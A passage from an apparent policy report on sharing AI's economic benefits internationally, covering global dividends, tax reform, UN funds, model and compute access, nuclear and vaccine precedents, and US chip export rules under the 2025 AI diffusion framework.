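| 1% of GWP | $1.26 trillion | $152 | $1,520 |
| Gross cost of a $12,000 basic income for American adults | $3.24 trillion | $390 | $3,900 |

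A global dividend could end the worst poverty long before it could replace a wage in a rich country. One per cent of gross world product (GWP) is six times what rich governments gave in aid in 2024, and several of them have made deep cuts since. Divided among the poorest tenth of people, it would give each more than $4 a day, which is more than most of them live on now. Paying $12,000 to everyone on Earth would cost about $100 trillion, or 79 per cent of GWP.

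Such large payments could disrupt a small economy. Malawians spend kwacha, so whoever ran the scheme would have to buy kwacha with dollars. That would raise the kwacha's value and make Malawi's exports more expensive. Prices barely rose in the Kenyan villages that received cash, but those villages could buy goods from the rest of Kenya. Raising the payment over several years would give farmers and importers time to respond.

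### Four routes

| Route | Who must agree | Who runs it | Where money leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate pledges | The boards of AI companies | A distributor or fund | Companies that never sign; pressure to spend at home |
| Taxing rights for customers' countries | Most large economies, above all the United States | National tax offices | Profits booked elsewhere; exemptions |
| A global fund | Donors, who must keep giving | A board and its staff | Unpaid pledges; overheads; corrupt officials |
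| Direct payments | Whoever supplies the money, and the recipients' governments | A charity or trust, through mobile phone accounts | Invented recipients; theft; fees |

Corporate pledges need the fewest parties to agree, but companies have political reasons to spend the money where their regulators and voters live. The shares that OpenAI and SpaceX have offered would stay in the United States. A pledge meant to benefit the whole world should therefore specify what fraction the distributor must spend outside the company's home country.

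### Taxing companies where their customers are

A country usually can't tax a foreign company's profit unless the company has an office or some other physical presence there. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed to change this. The OECD brokered the deal, which had two parts, called pillars.

Pillar One would have let the countries where the largest and most profitable multinationals have their customers tax a quarter of each company's profit above 10 per cent of its revenue. At its latest pace, NVIDIA takes in $463 billion a year and makes $261 billion in profit. Ten per cent of its revenue is $46 billion, which leaves $215 billion of profit, and a quarter of that is $54 billion. If a tenth of the final customers were in developing countries, those countries could tax $5.4 billion of that profit. A 25 per cent tax would raise $1.3 billion, about as much as NVIDIA would owe under the Windfall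 Clause.

The treaty could not take effect without the United States, because so many of the affected companies have their headquarters there. Negotiators missed their June 2024 deadline for signing it, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that the OECD deal had no force in the United States. Countries that act alone risk retaliation. Canada dropped its own tax on digital companies in June 2025, days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A token tax on American AI companies would probably provoke a similar threat.

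Pillar Two set a minimum tax of 15 per cent for large multinationals, and many countries have adopted it. Suppose a company books $100 of profit in a tax haven that charges 5 per cent. The group then owes a further $10. The haven has the first chance to collect it, then the parent company's home country, then other countries where the group operates. The minimum tax makes havens less useful, but it sends very little money to countries whose people only buy the product.

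In January 2026, 147 countries and territories agreed to weaken the minimum tax rules for American companies. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) traces the change to a political agreement the G7 countries made in June 2025. According to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026), groups with an American parent are now exempt from most of the rules because American law has its own minimum taxes. The accounting firm RSM noted that only the United States qualified when the arrangement was announced. If the haven in the example doesn't collect the $10 from an American company, no other country can collect it under these rules.

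A country can still top up the tax on profits that a company books there, which *Pillar Two* (Danes, 2026) describes as the main protection for domestic tax bases. This helps Ireland, where American companies book enormous profits, far more than it helps Malawi, where they book almost none.

In *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, Milin and Georges call the new system flawed but prefer it to abandoning the minimum tax. According to RegFollower, other critics think the momentum for reform has moved from the OECD to the United Nations. But the United States walked out of the UN's tax negotiations in February 2025, so a UN treaty would also lack the crucial US signature.

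### Sharing the seabed

Governments have tried before to share a windfall that nobody had yet earned. In 1982 they adopted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which declared the deep seabed beyond national control "the common heritage of mankind". The seabed holds lumps of metal-rich rock, which many people expected to be very profitable to mine. Under the convention, a new International Seabed Authority would license mining companies, collect royalties for all of humanity and run its own mining business, the Enterprise. Private miners would have to sell the Enterprise their technology, and member states would have to help pay for its first mine.

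The United States and several other industrial countries refused to join on those terms. In 1994 governments dropped the compulsory technology sales, the duty to finance the Enterprise and the limits on production. Most rich countries then joined, but the United States still has not. Jaeckel and colleagues (2016) judged that the common heritage principle was still largely untested and the future of the Enterprise uncertain.

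The International Seabed Authority has distributed no mining royalties, because no company has mined the international seabed commercially under its rules. Its *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Sea Mining* (2022) still described royalties as future income. *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing* reports that the rules for dividing royalties remain at an early stage and that about 40 countries want a moratorium on mining for environmental reasons. The lack of payments therefore reflects doubts about mining as well as disagreement over sharing.

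Even if mining starts, the payments may be tiny. Bombaka and Tippet, in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, concluded that current proposals would return virtually nothing to developing countries and that most of the value would go to a few companies. Greenpeace, which campaigns against deep-sea mining, commissioned their study. Miners may also be able to avoid the Authority. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up mining licences for international waters under American law.

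This history weakens the argument that agreement is easier to reach early because nobody yet knows who will win. Governments agreed on rules for the seabed before anyone had made money from it, but countries with mining companies could already guess that they would be paying, so they held out for better terms. The likely payers are even easier to identify with AI.

### The UN's request for $3 billion

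A voluntary fund doesn't require a treaty, but it does depend on donors. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) proposed a Global Fund for AI that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, it would help countries with almost no AI capacity get basic skills, data, models and computing power. It would not pay people who lose their jobs. If the fund divided $3 billion equally among the 92 countries that the UN classifies as vulnerable, each would get about $33 million.

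The UN's model is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which releases money as countries meet agreed targets. Its board includes donors, recipient governments and people affected by the diseases, and independent experts review each proposal. The fund has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, or nearly $3 billion a year. Paying a dividend of 1 per cent of GWP would mean moving about 450 times as much each year.

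The UN suggests that large technology platforms could donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of their transactions to the AI fund. Raising $3 billion would take $30 trillion of transactions at the lower rate and $6 trillion at the higher one. The UN compares this to the airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. But passengers have to pay that charge where governments have adopted it, whereas the platforms could stop donating at any time.

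Bonds would hold donors to their promises more firmly. Governments have signed legally binding pledges to fund the vaccine alliance Gavi over 10 to 20 years. Investors buy bonds backed by these pledges, so Gavi gets the money immediately, and the governments repay the investors later. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the first five years. The bonds don't create new money, though, since the governments still have to pay.

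In February 2026 the UN's Secretary-General, António Guterres, set a target of $3 billion for the AI fund, which he called less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). In July he told governments that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). The fund's target is about 0.6 per cent of that amount. In late November, EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) still described the fund as a proposal and reported no pledges. A summit in Barbados had just urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' AI capacity, but Xinhua's report on it gave no amounts (*Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks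 worldwide*, 2026).

A 2025 summit resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund for Africa, but the UN warned that several recent announcements had not identified a source of money. The American government is unlikely to donate. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports.

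### Paying people directly

The Windfall Trust, which grew out of the Future of Life Institute's work on the Windfall Clause, wants to pay individuals instead of governments. According to the Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, it would start with the poorest people so that the lowest income in the world steadily rises. The amount NVIDIA would currently owe under the Clause could fund payments of $1 a day to about 3.5 million people, while one per cent of gross world product could fund the same payments to about 3.5 billion.

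Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Trust, wants people to have a legal right to the money. Alaska's legislators can cut its dividend, but the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians protects its members' share of casino revenue in tribal law. Members receive $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year, and children's shares stay in trust until they grow up. No world parliament exists to pass a similar law for everyone, so a global trust would have to rely on the law of the country where it registered. The project has considered a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust, a Singapore company and a waqf (a perpetual trust under Islamic law), according to the Foresight Institute. American companies generally can't deduct gifts to foreign charities from their taxes, so the trust would probably need an American charity to receive their donations.

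Yelizarova thinks the original Windfall Clause is too easy to evade. Her alternatives include shares in AI companies, and taxes that governments would partly pass on to a global fund. AI providers could also require customers that automate much of their workforce to pay into the fund. But if only one provider required this, it would lose those customers to its rivals.

Yelizarova expects governments to become more willing to share if AI causes a crisis, as they did in 1944 when they created the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. This is a good reason to have a tested scheme ready. But a crisis can also make countries more selfish, as in the early 1930s, when many responded to the Depression by raising tariffs.

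The Kenyan trials show that a charity can send regular payments to thousands of poor villagers by mobile phone. Doing so for billions of people would require reliable identity checks in countries where many people have no identity documents. Paying individuals directly keeps the money away from corrupt ministries, but the staff who handle the payments can still steal it. In 2022 employees of GiveDirectly, the charity that ran the Kenyan payments, stole about $900,000 meant for poor families in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A hostile government could also block the payments, tax them or demand the list of recipients.

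### Who has a claim

The simplest argument for sharing money globally is that a dollar does more good for someone who has very little. Other arguments concern what people are owed. AI exposes people everywhere to lost work and dangerous accidents, and most of them had no say in building it. If smoke from a factory ruins a neighbour's crops, the factory's owner owes the neighbour compensation, even across a border. But this argument supports paying the people AI harms rather than paying everyone the same amount, since some people, such as a Kenyan student who gets a good, cheap AI tutor, may be better off overall.

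The argument that AI companies owe the public for their training material also applies worldwide. Yelizarova proposes exempting the companies from copyright in exchange for an income for the public. Nayebi adds that AI also depends on workers, minerals and public research in many countries, so the country that taxes a company may not have the only fair claim to its profits. But these contributions are very unequal. A dividend proportional to people's contributions of training data would go largely to English speakers in rich countries, and the roughly two billion people who don't use the internet would get almost nothing. To justify equal payments, one has to treat human knowledge as a common inheritance.

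Opponents argue that a state's first duty is to its own citizens, who obey its laws, pay its taxes and can vote its leaders out. American taxpayers also funded much of the research behind AI. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 2005 that people owe one another full economic justice only if they live under the same government, but that everyone has a duty to relieve desperate need. A more practical worry is that voters who see money going abroad while their neighbours lose their jobs might end the scheme.

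A government can put its own citizens first and still help people elsewhere. If the United States raised the $3.24 trillion gross cost of a $12,000 basic income and sent 5 per cent of it abroad, that would be $162 billion, more than three quarters of all rich countries' aid in 2024. The argument for putting citizens first also applies mainly to tax money. A company's owners may promise their profits to anyone, and a country that taxes an AI company's sales to its own people is raising its own revenue rather than asking for aid.

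Governments may also share for selfish reasons. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* notes that the United States might support benefit sharing to further its economic and security interests. That could persuade politicians who are unmoved by the moral arguments, but the money would tend to go to useful allies, many of which are not poor.

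## Sharing models and computing power with other countries

Governments and companies can share AI itself as well as the money made from it. Claire Dennis and colleagues at GovAI define international benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. They list three things to share: the resources for building AI (computing power, data, skills and training methods), access to finished models, and financial proceeds.

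Some people want to share models and computing power with poorer countries to help their economies grow faster. Others want those countries to have technological self-determination, meaning the ability to build, adopt and regulate technology on their own terms. Governments of countries with leading AI companies may share to gain allies, export markets or other countries' agreement to safety rules.

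These motives can conflict. A cheap subscription to an American model could help Kenyan farmers and still leave Kenya dependent on an American company. Anyone who cares about self-determination will object to that dependence, but a diplomat who wants Kenya's vote may find it useful.

Markets may spread much of the benefit on their own. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's Llama 2 model, and the price of using AI keeps falling. But in January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month, at least a fifth of the average income in the poorest countries. Lower prices don't help people who are offline, and only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa used the internet in 2023.

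### Technology or money?

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone on Earth has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. It begins with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps for difficult births and kept them secret for more than a century to protect their business. In 1959 Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the modern seat belt, and the company let every other car maker use the design for free.

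They give five arguments for sharing: human rights, the great good it could do with little sacrifice, the unfairness of where people happen to be born, the world's shared stock of knowledge, and unjust rules in the global economy. They concede that no single argument is decisive. The argument from rights, for example, supports giving a sick person medicine but is weaker once people's basic needs are met. They accept that inventors may deserve a larger reward than others, but not that inventors may keep all the benefit.

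Both authors work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names. Following their argument would cost AI companies money, but they leave open how much, and a company could meet its duty by selling widely at affordable prices. Their most demanding point is that a benefit counts only if people can use it, so a free model would not count as a benefit to a village without electricity.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think technology sometimes helps poor people more than money does, because aid often comes with conditions, while mobile phones spread without them. GovAI's researchers point out that recipients can spend cash on AI or anything else. Whether technology or cash is better depends largely on how much it costs to supply the technology to one more recipient. Letting another country download a model costs the developer almost nothing, apart from lost sales. But $100 of computing time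 uses about $100 of chips and electricity, and a clinic that needs a refrigerator would rather have the cash.

### Four forms of access

| Form | What the recipient needs | What it gains | What the giver can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised use over the internet | Devices, electricity and a connection | The newest models, with no chips to buy | Everything, immediately |
| Downloadable weights | Chips to run the model and engineers to adapt it | A model it can change, use privately and keep | Only future versions |
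| A local data centre | Reliable power, cooling and skilled operators | Its own capacity to run and adapt models | Repairs, software updates and replacement chips |
| A share in a joint laboratory | Money, researchers and a place in the negotiations | Skills, research results and a vote | Funding, staff and later results |

Subsidised use is the quickest option to set up. The $33 million that each vulnerable country might get from the UN's proposed AI fund would buy a year's subscription at $20 a month for about 137,000 people. A company could also charge less in poor countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do, though customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price. The supplier can see how people use the model and can block an abuser or, just as easily, a whole country.

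An open-weight model, whose weights can be downloaded, gives a country much more independence. Most leading models work best in English, and a local team can adapt an open-weight model to another language or to local crops and diseases. Downloading the model is free, but running it for millions of people takes many chips, which the country must buy or rent.

A local data centre gives a country the most control if the country owns it. If a foreign company owns the building and the chips, the arrangement is closer to subsidised use. The country also needs people to run the data centre, and many of them leave the country. In 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there, according to figures that GovAI cites.

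Few countries could use a data centre to build a leading model from scratch. The computing power to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost an estimated $78 million, more than twice each country's $33 million. Adapting existing models is more realistic.

Members of a joint laboratory share its cost, as the European members of the physics laboratory CERN do. A member with no researchers to send would gain little beyond its vote and whatever the laboratory published.

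### Access in return for safety rules

Several proposals would give countries access to AI if they accept safety rules. This bargain depends on six premises:

1. Careless use of AI in one country can harm people in others, so countries with leading models gain when others follow the rules.
2. The recipient could otherwise break the rules, or help someone else to.
3. The recipient values the access more than the freedom it gives up, and cannot get something nearly as good elsewhere.
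4. Inspectors can tell whether it is keeping the rules.
5. The giver can cut off a country that breaks the rules, and will keep supplying one that follows them.
6. The access does not make the rules much easier to break.

The first premise is strong, because cyberattacks and engineered diseases cross borders. The second holds only for some countries. The United Arab Emirates, where companies are trying to build frontier models, has a lot to offer in a bargain. Malawi can offer little more than a promise not to host data centres for companies avoiding rules elsewhere. A scheme built only on this bargain would therefore tend to reward the countries that could cause trouble and neglect the poorest.

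Open-weight models weaken the third premise. Suppose access to the best models would add $5 billion a year to a country's economy, and following the rules would cost it $2 billion. With no alternative, the country gains $3 billion by signing. But if it can download a free model that adds $4 billion, signing brings only $1 billion more and still costs $2 billion, so it should refuse.

The decision also depends on how much the country trusts the giver. If the free model adds only $2 billion, signing costs the country $2 billion but brings an extra $3 billion only if the giver keeps its promise. The country should then sign only if it thinks the chance of that is above two thirds.

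AI inspectors have an advantage over nuclear inspectors because they have fewer suppliers to track. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield proposes that only countries with certified safety rules should be able to import the most advanced chips. He accepts that the plan would be much less useful if developers learned to build dangerous models with far less computing power.

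The fifth premise contains a conflict, because access that a giver can cut off instantly helps enforce rules but also lets the giver make new demands later. An independent body could decide whether a country has broken the rules, and a reserve could protect countries from losing access in political disputes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, keeps a stock of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their supply through no fault of their own. A neutral body could hold a similar reserve of computing time.

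The sixth premise fails if sharing helps a lagging country catch up and compete. In the earlier example from Bova and colleagues' race model, the leader would cut safety further if its advantage were halved, raising the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 per cent. Sharing finished medical tools or the profits from AI would carry less of this risk than sharing training methods.

### One laboratory, or many under one treaty

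The mildest proposal is a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or build models and supply them to countries that markets serve badly. It could set prices by ability to pay, fund training, and require members to follow safety rules. But many poor countries lack electricity, internet connections and skills more than they lack models, and distributing very capable models could spread dangerous ones.

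Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a highly secure laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would ban all other training runs above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ calculations. They would share the laboratory's scientific discoveries first and any economic gains later, since another country can use a discovery such as a cure for cancer at almost no extra cost. Many countries would join the ban, but only a few might take part in the most sensitive research.

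The proposal does not address whether governments would agree to this. Belfield puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, 20 times the limit, so the ban would stop every leading company from training its next model. If the countries that controlled the laboratory stopped sharing, the other members would have no alternative, because they would have given up their own research.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a conditional treaty instead. Companies could keep developing AI, but public safety institutes would audit any model above a set amount of computing power, and governments would have to pause a project if the institutes found the risk unacceptable. The same rules would apply to a joint laboratory. The paper lists shared resources, joint research and trade as possible incentives for countries to sign. It cites earlier research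 finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include a means of enforcement.

The treaty would need both the United States and China. Neither needs to be given AI, so benefit sharing could persuade other countries to join but could not sustain the agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a stronger arrangement in which each member holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure and could halt development by withholding it. It also points out that a reputation for keeping agreements is worth more if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with the rest. That is uncertain, and if they stopped gaining, they would have less reason to keep sharing.

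### What the nuclear bargain delivered

The closest precedent is nuclear energy. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which countries with nuclear technology would help others use it for electricity, medicine and research. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) turned this into a formal bargain in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. Under Article IV, all members promised to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses.

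The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets firmer duties for countries without nuclear weapons than for the countries that promised to help them. A country without weapons had to begin negotiating its inspection agreement within 180 days of the treaty taking effect, or by the day it joined if that was later. Article IV sets no amount, deadline or penalty for the countries that promised help. Article V promised cheap access to nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, but no country ever received any, because using them this way proved dirty and impractical. An AI treaty that promised a particular product could become outdated in the same way, so promising a share of computing power or spending would be safer.

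Some civilian nuclear aid did contribute to weapons. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations describes how civilian aid to Iran indirectly helped its weapons programme, including secret experiments between 1988 and 1992 that used material from its Tehran research reactor.

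Researchers disagree about how typical these cases are. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements and found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons, or to succeed once they tried.

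Both findings can be true, because Fuhrmann counted agreements to transfer technology or knowledge, while Miller looked at countries building or running power reactors. Governments that already wanted a bomb may also have sought civilian help. Miller's explanation is the most useful part for AI. A power programme makes a country better able to build a weapon, but it also brings in inspectors and foreign suppliers who may notice a weapons effort, and it makes the country depend on a fuel supply it could lose.

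A supplier can watch for misuse and cut off access when people use its AI over the internet, but it can do neither once they have downloaded the weights. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003, and a country that leaves keeps whatever its engineers have learned.

### Late vaccines

COVAX shows how a promise to share can fail when supplies are short. The World Health Organization and its partners set it up in 2020 to buy covid-19 vaccines for the whole world. They planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but delivered the billionth in mid-January 2022 and took until the end of 2023 to get close to 2 billion.

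Rich countries had signed their own contracts with vaccine makers early, so they got doses first. COVAX relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and in spring 2021 India halted exports to vaccinate its own people. In December 2021 poorer countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses, mainly because the doses would soon expire.

Chips and computing time could follow the same pattern, because the countries that make them will want them most during a shortage. A recipient is safer with chips already in its own data centre, or with a contract that fixes its place in the queue, than with a pledge of future surplus. Donated chips can also be nearly obsolete when they arrive. Models are easier to share in a crisis, since giving one country a copy doesn't reduce the supply for others.

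### Misuse against dependence

The more freely a country can use a shared model, the harder it is for anyone to stop misuse. As of 2026, American companies are no longer the only ones deciding how freely to share models. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

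Moonshot tried to make its model safer to share by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous version had scored 33 per cent, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further.

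By contrast, in April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at hacking than earlier models, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Restricting access protected people everywhere to some extent, because software companies' fixes also reach their foreign customers. But a private company decided who got the model. A hospital or electricity company without access, in Ghana or anywhere else, had to wait for others to fix its software and could not use the model to check systems it had built itself.

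The delay is also short. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that downloadable models would match a restricted one in about half a year. People also misuse models they access over the internet. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that attackers were using both cheap open models and illegally resold access to closed ones. The UK agency said ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.

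This evidence favours sharing in stages. A developer with a dangerous new model could first give supervised access to people who defend hospitals, banks and power grids, and reserve places for poorer countries. It could open the model to the public once its safeguards worked, and release the weights only after testing what the model could do without those safeguards. A model that could help someone cause a pandemic might never be safe to release. Most uses that matter to poor countries, such as teaching, translation and advice for farmers, do not need the most dangerous abilities, so these countries would lose little if developers withheld those abilities.

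Under staged access, countries would still depend on the developer, because it would still control the newest models. A country could keep a slightly older open-weight model running on its own chips, so that schools and clinics would have a worse service instead of none if a foreign supplier cut off access.

### What exists in 2026

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) found that AI governance lacked systematic mechanisms for sharing AI's benefits. The schemes announced since then have led mainly to meetings and provided little computing power. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. GovAI researchers had suggested the dialogue as a place to negotiate benefit sharing.

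In February 2026, governments met in New Delhi for the AI Impact Summit, which produced a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The charter promotes wider access to the basic resources for AI, but it is voluntary, so it doesn't entitle any country to a set number of chips. India's government has done more domestically by subsidising computing time for local developers.

China made "shared benefits" one of three basic principles of its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. Poorer countries might welcome an alternative to American suppliers, but they should ask of either what they would receive, who could withdraw it, and what they would have to do in return. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) warns that rivalry between the United States and China strongly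 affects how AI's benefits spread.

American support has been small. From January 2020 to September 2023, the US Export-Import Bank approved nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI, or about $2 million a year. In 2024 the State Department announced a $100 million partnership for AI access and training in developing countries. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced far more, $1 billion for a digital programme in Kenya, but that money is an investment rather than a gift.

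Regional schemes have grown fastest where countries are already rich. European Union members share supercomputers, and Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026) reports plans for seven very large computing centres costing about €30 billion, more than ten times the target for the UN's proposed AI fund. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes international coordination of computing power and chips, with help for developing countries modelled partly on the World Trade Organization's technical assistance. Governments now competing for the same chips would have to agree to this.

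The most valuable AI resource that most countries have received is probably the open-weight models that companies released for their own commercial reasons. No treaty obliges those companies to continue. In November 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba, which had released the weights of many earlier models, launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing its weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

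## Export rules that decide who gets AI chips and models

A country that wants its own AI chips needs permission as well as money. American companies design most of the advanced chips, and the United States claims authority over their export even when a factory in Taiwan makes them. Its rules therefore help determine which countries can build large data centres, how large those centres can be, and on what terms they can be built. The rules are meant to protect national security, but they can also block a purchase or gift that would help a poorer country use AI.

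The most detailed official plan for dividing computing power among countries is the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published in January 2025, during President Biden's last week in office. The Trump administration dropped the plan two days before the 15 May deadline for companies to comply.

### Three groups of countries

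| Group | Members | Rule for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | The United States and 18 others, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan | No limit and usually no licence |
| Middle group | Everyone else, including India, Brazil, Kenya, Poland and Israel | Licences up to a national cap, with several ways to get more |
| Embargoed group | 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, plus Macau | Licences usually refused |

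The Bureau chose allies whose governments guard against smuggling and whose companies would likely use AI in ways that serve shared security interests. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists the embargoed countries, which include Afghanistan, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Some of the world's poorest people live in these countries, and even a hospital in Kinshasa could not have used the framework's exemption for small orders.

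The rules depended on where a buyer had its headquarters as well as where it was located. A Chinese company's branch in Germany fell under the rules for China, and a Polish company would have needed a licence for a data centre in Germany.

### Counting processing power

The framework set its quotas in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. NVIDIA's H100, a leading chip of 2023, does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

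| Limit | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National cap for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National cap after an agreement with the United States | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One trusted national operator, early 2026 | 1.9 billion | 120,000 |
| One trusted national operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The small-order exemption let a university or hospital buy up to 1,700 chips a year without a licence. These chips did not count towards the national cap, and the White House expected the exemption to cover the overwhelming majority of orders (*Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

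Larger orders needed a licence. The Bureau would normally approve them until the country reached its cap, and then refuse the rest. The cap covered the whole period to the end of 2027, so a country that bought 50,000 H100s in 2025 could get no more under ordinary licences unless some of them broke or left the country. A chip twice as powerful counted twice as much toward the cap.

Every middle-group country had the same cap, whatever its population. That came to one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for every eight in Iceland. A cap based on population would have been fairer, but it would have let India build the kind of huge training cluster that the Bureau wanted to keep among close allies.

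The cap also favoured whoever ordered first. Each application had to include a purchase order, and the Bureau only kept a running total of what it had licensed. The framework gave the importing country's government no power to divide the cap, so one cloud company could have used all of it before a public research centre had raised any money.

### Trusted operators

Data-centre operators that met strict security standards could obtain one of two types of "validated end user" status, which exempted their chips from the national cap.

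Companies based in the United States or a close ally could apply for universal status, which let them build in any country outside the embargoed group. They could put at most a quarter of their computing power outside the close allies, and at most 7 per cent in any one middle-group country. An American company also had to keep at least half its computing power in the United States. A company with a million H100s could therefore install up to 70,000 in Kenya and 250,000 across the middle group.

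National status was open to middle-group companies too, but it covered one country at a time and came with the limits in the table. The Bureau set those limits about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Several operators could qualify in the same country, each with its own limit, so a country that satisfied the United States could get far more chips than the cap of 50,000 otherwise allowed.

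### Copies of closed models

The framework would also have imposed the first American export controls on the weights, or trained parameters, of AI models. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, about five times the estimated number for GPT-4. The Bureau would normally have refused a licence to any company based outside the closely allied countries. A company based in an allied country could have stored the weights in a secure data centre in a middle-group country.

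The control also covered foreign models trained on chips subject to American rules. It exempted open-weight models and closed models no more capable than the best open-weight one. Open-weight models were only a few months behind the best closed models in 2026, so the control would have applied to little besides the newest closed models.

People in the middle group of countries could still use any of these models over the internet. A Kenyan bank, for example, could have paid for access to the best American model but could not have kept its own copy.

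### A 60,000-chip data centre in Kenya

Suppose investors had wanted to open a data centre with 60,000 H100s in Kenya in early 2026. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips alone would have cost $1.8 billion. The table shows each legal route under the framework.

| Route | Would it be enough? | What Kenya or the operator would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | No. At 1,700 chips a year, it would take 35 years | A yearly limit and written promises about use |
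| Ordinary licences | No. The cap is 10,000 chips too low, even if nobody else in Kenya buys any | American review of each order |
| Ordinary licences after a government agreement | Yes, with room for 40,000 more | Aligning Kenya's policies on export control, technology security and clean energy with America's |
| A Kenyan operator with national status | Yes | A government agreement, strict security and American inspections |
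| An allied company with universal status | Yes, if the company owns at least 857,000 H100s worldwide | Foreign ownership of the data centre |
| Renting chips in another country | Yes, for running models | No data centre in Kenya, and no training of the largest models |

The conditions would have required the Kenyan operator to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies, screen its staff, and give the Bureau a list of its customers. The site would have needed windowless server rooms and either round-the-clock patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. The operator would also have had to report its chips to the United States twice a year, open its records to inspectors, and get permission before training a model above the 10²⁶ threshold.

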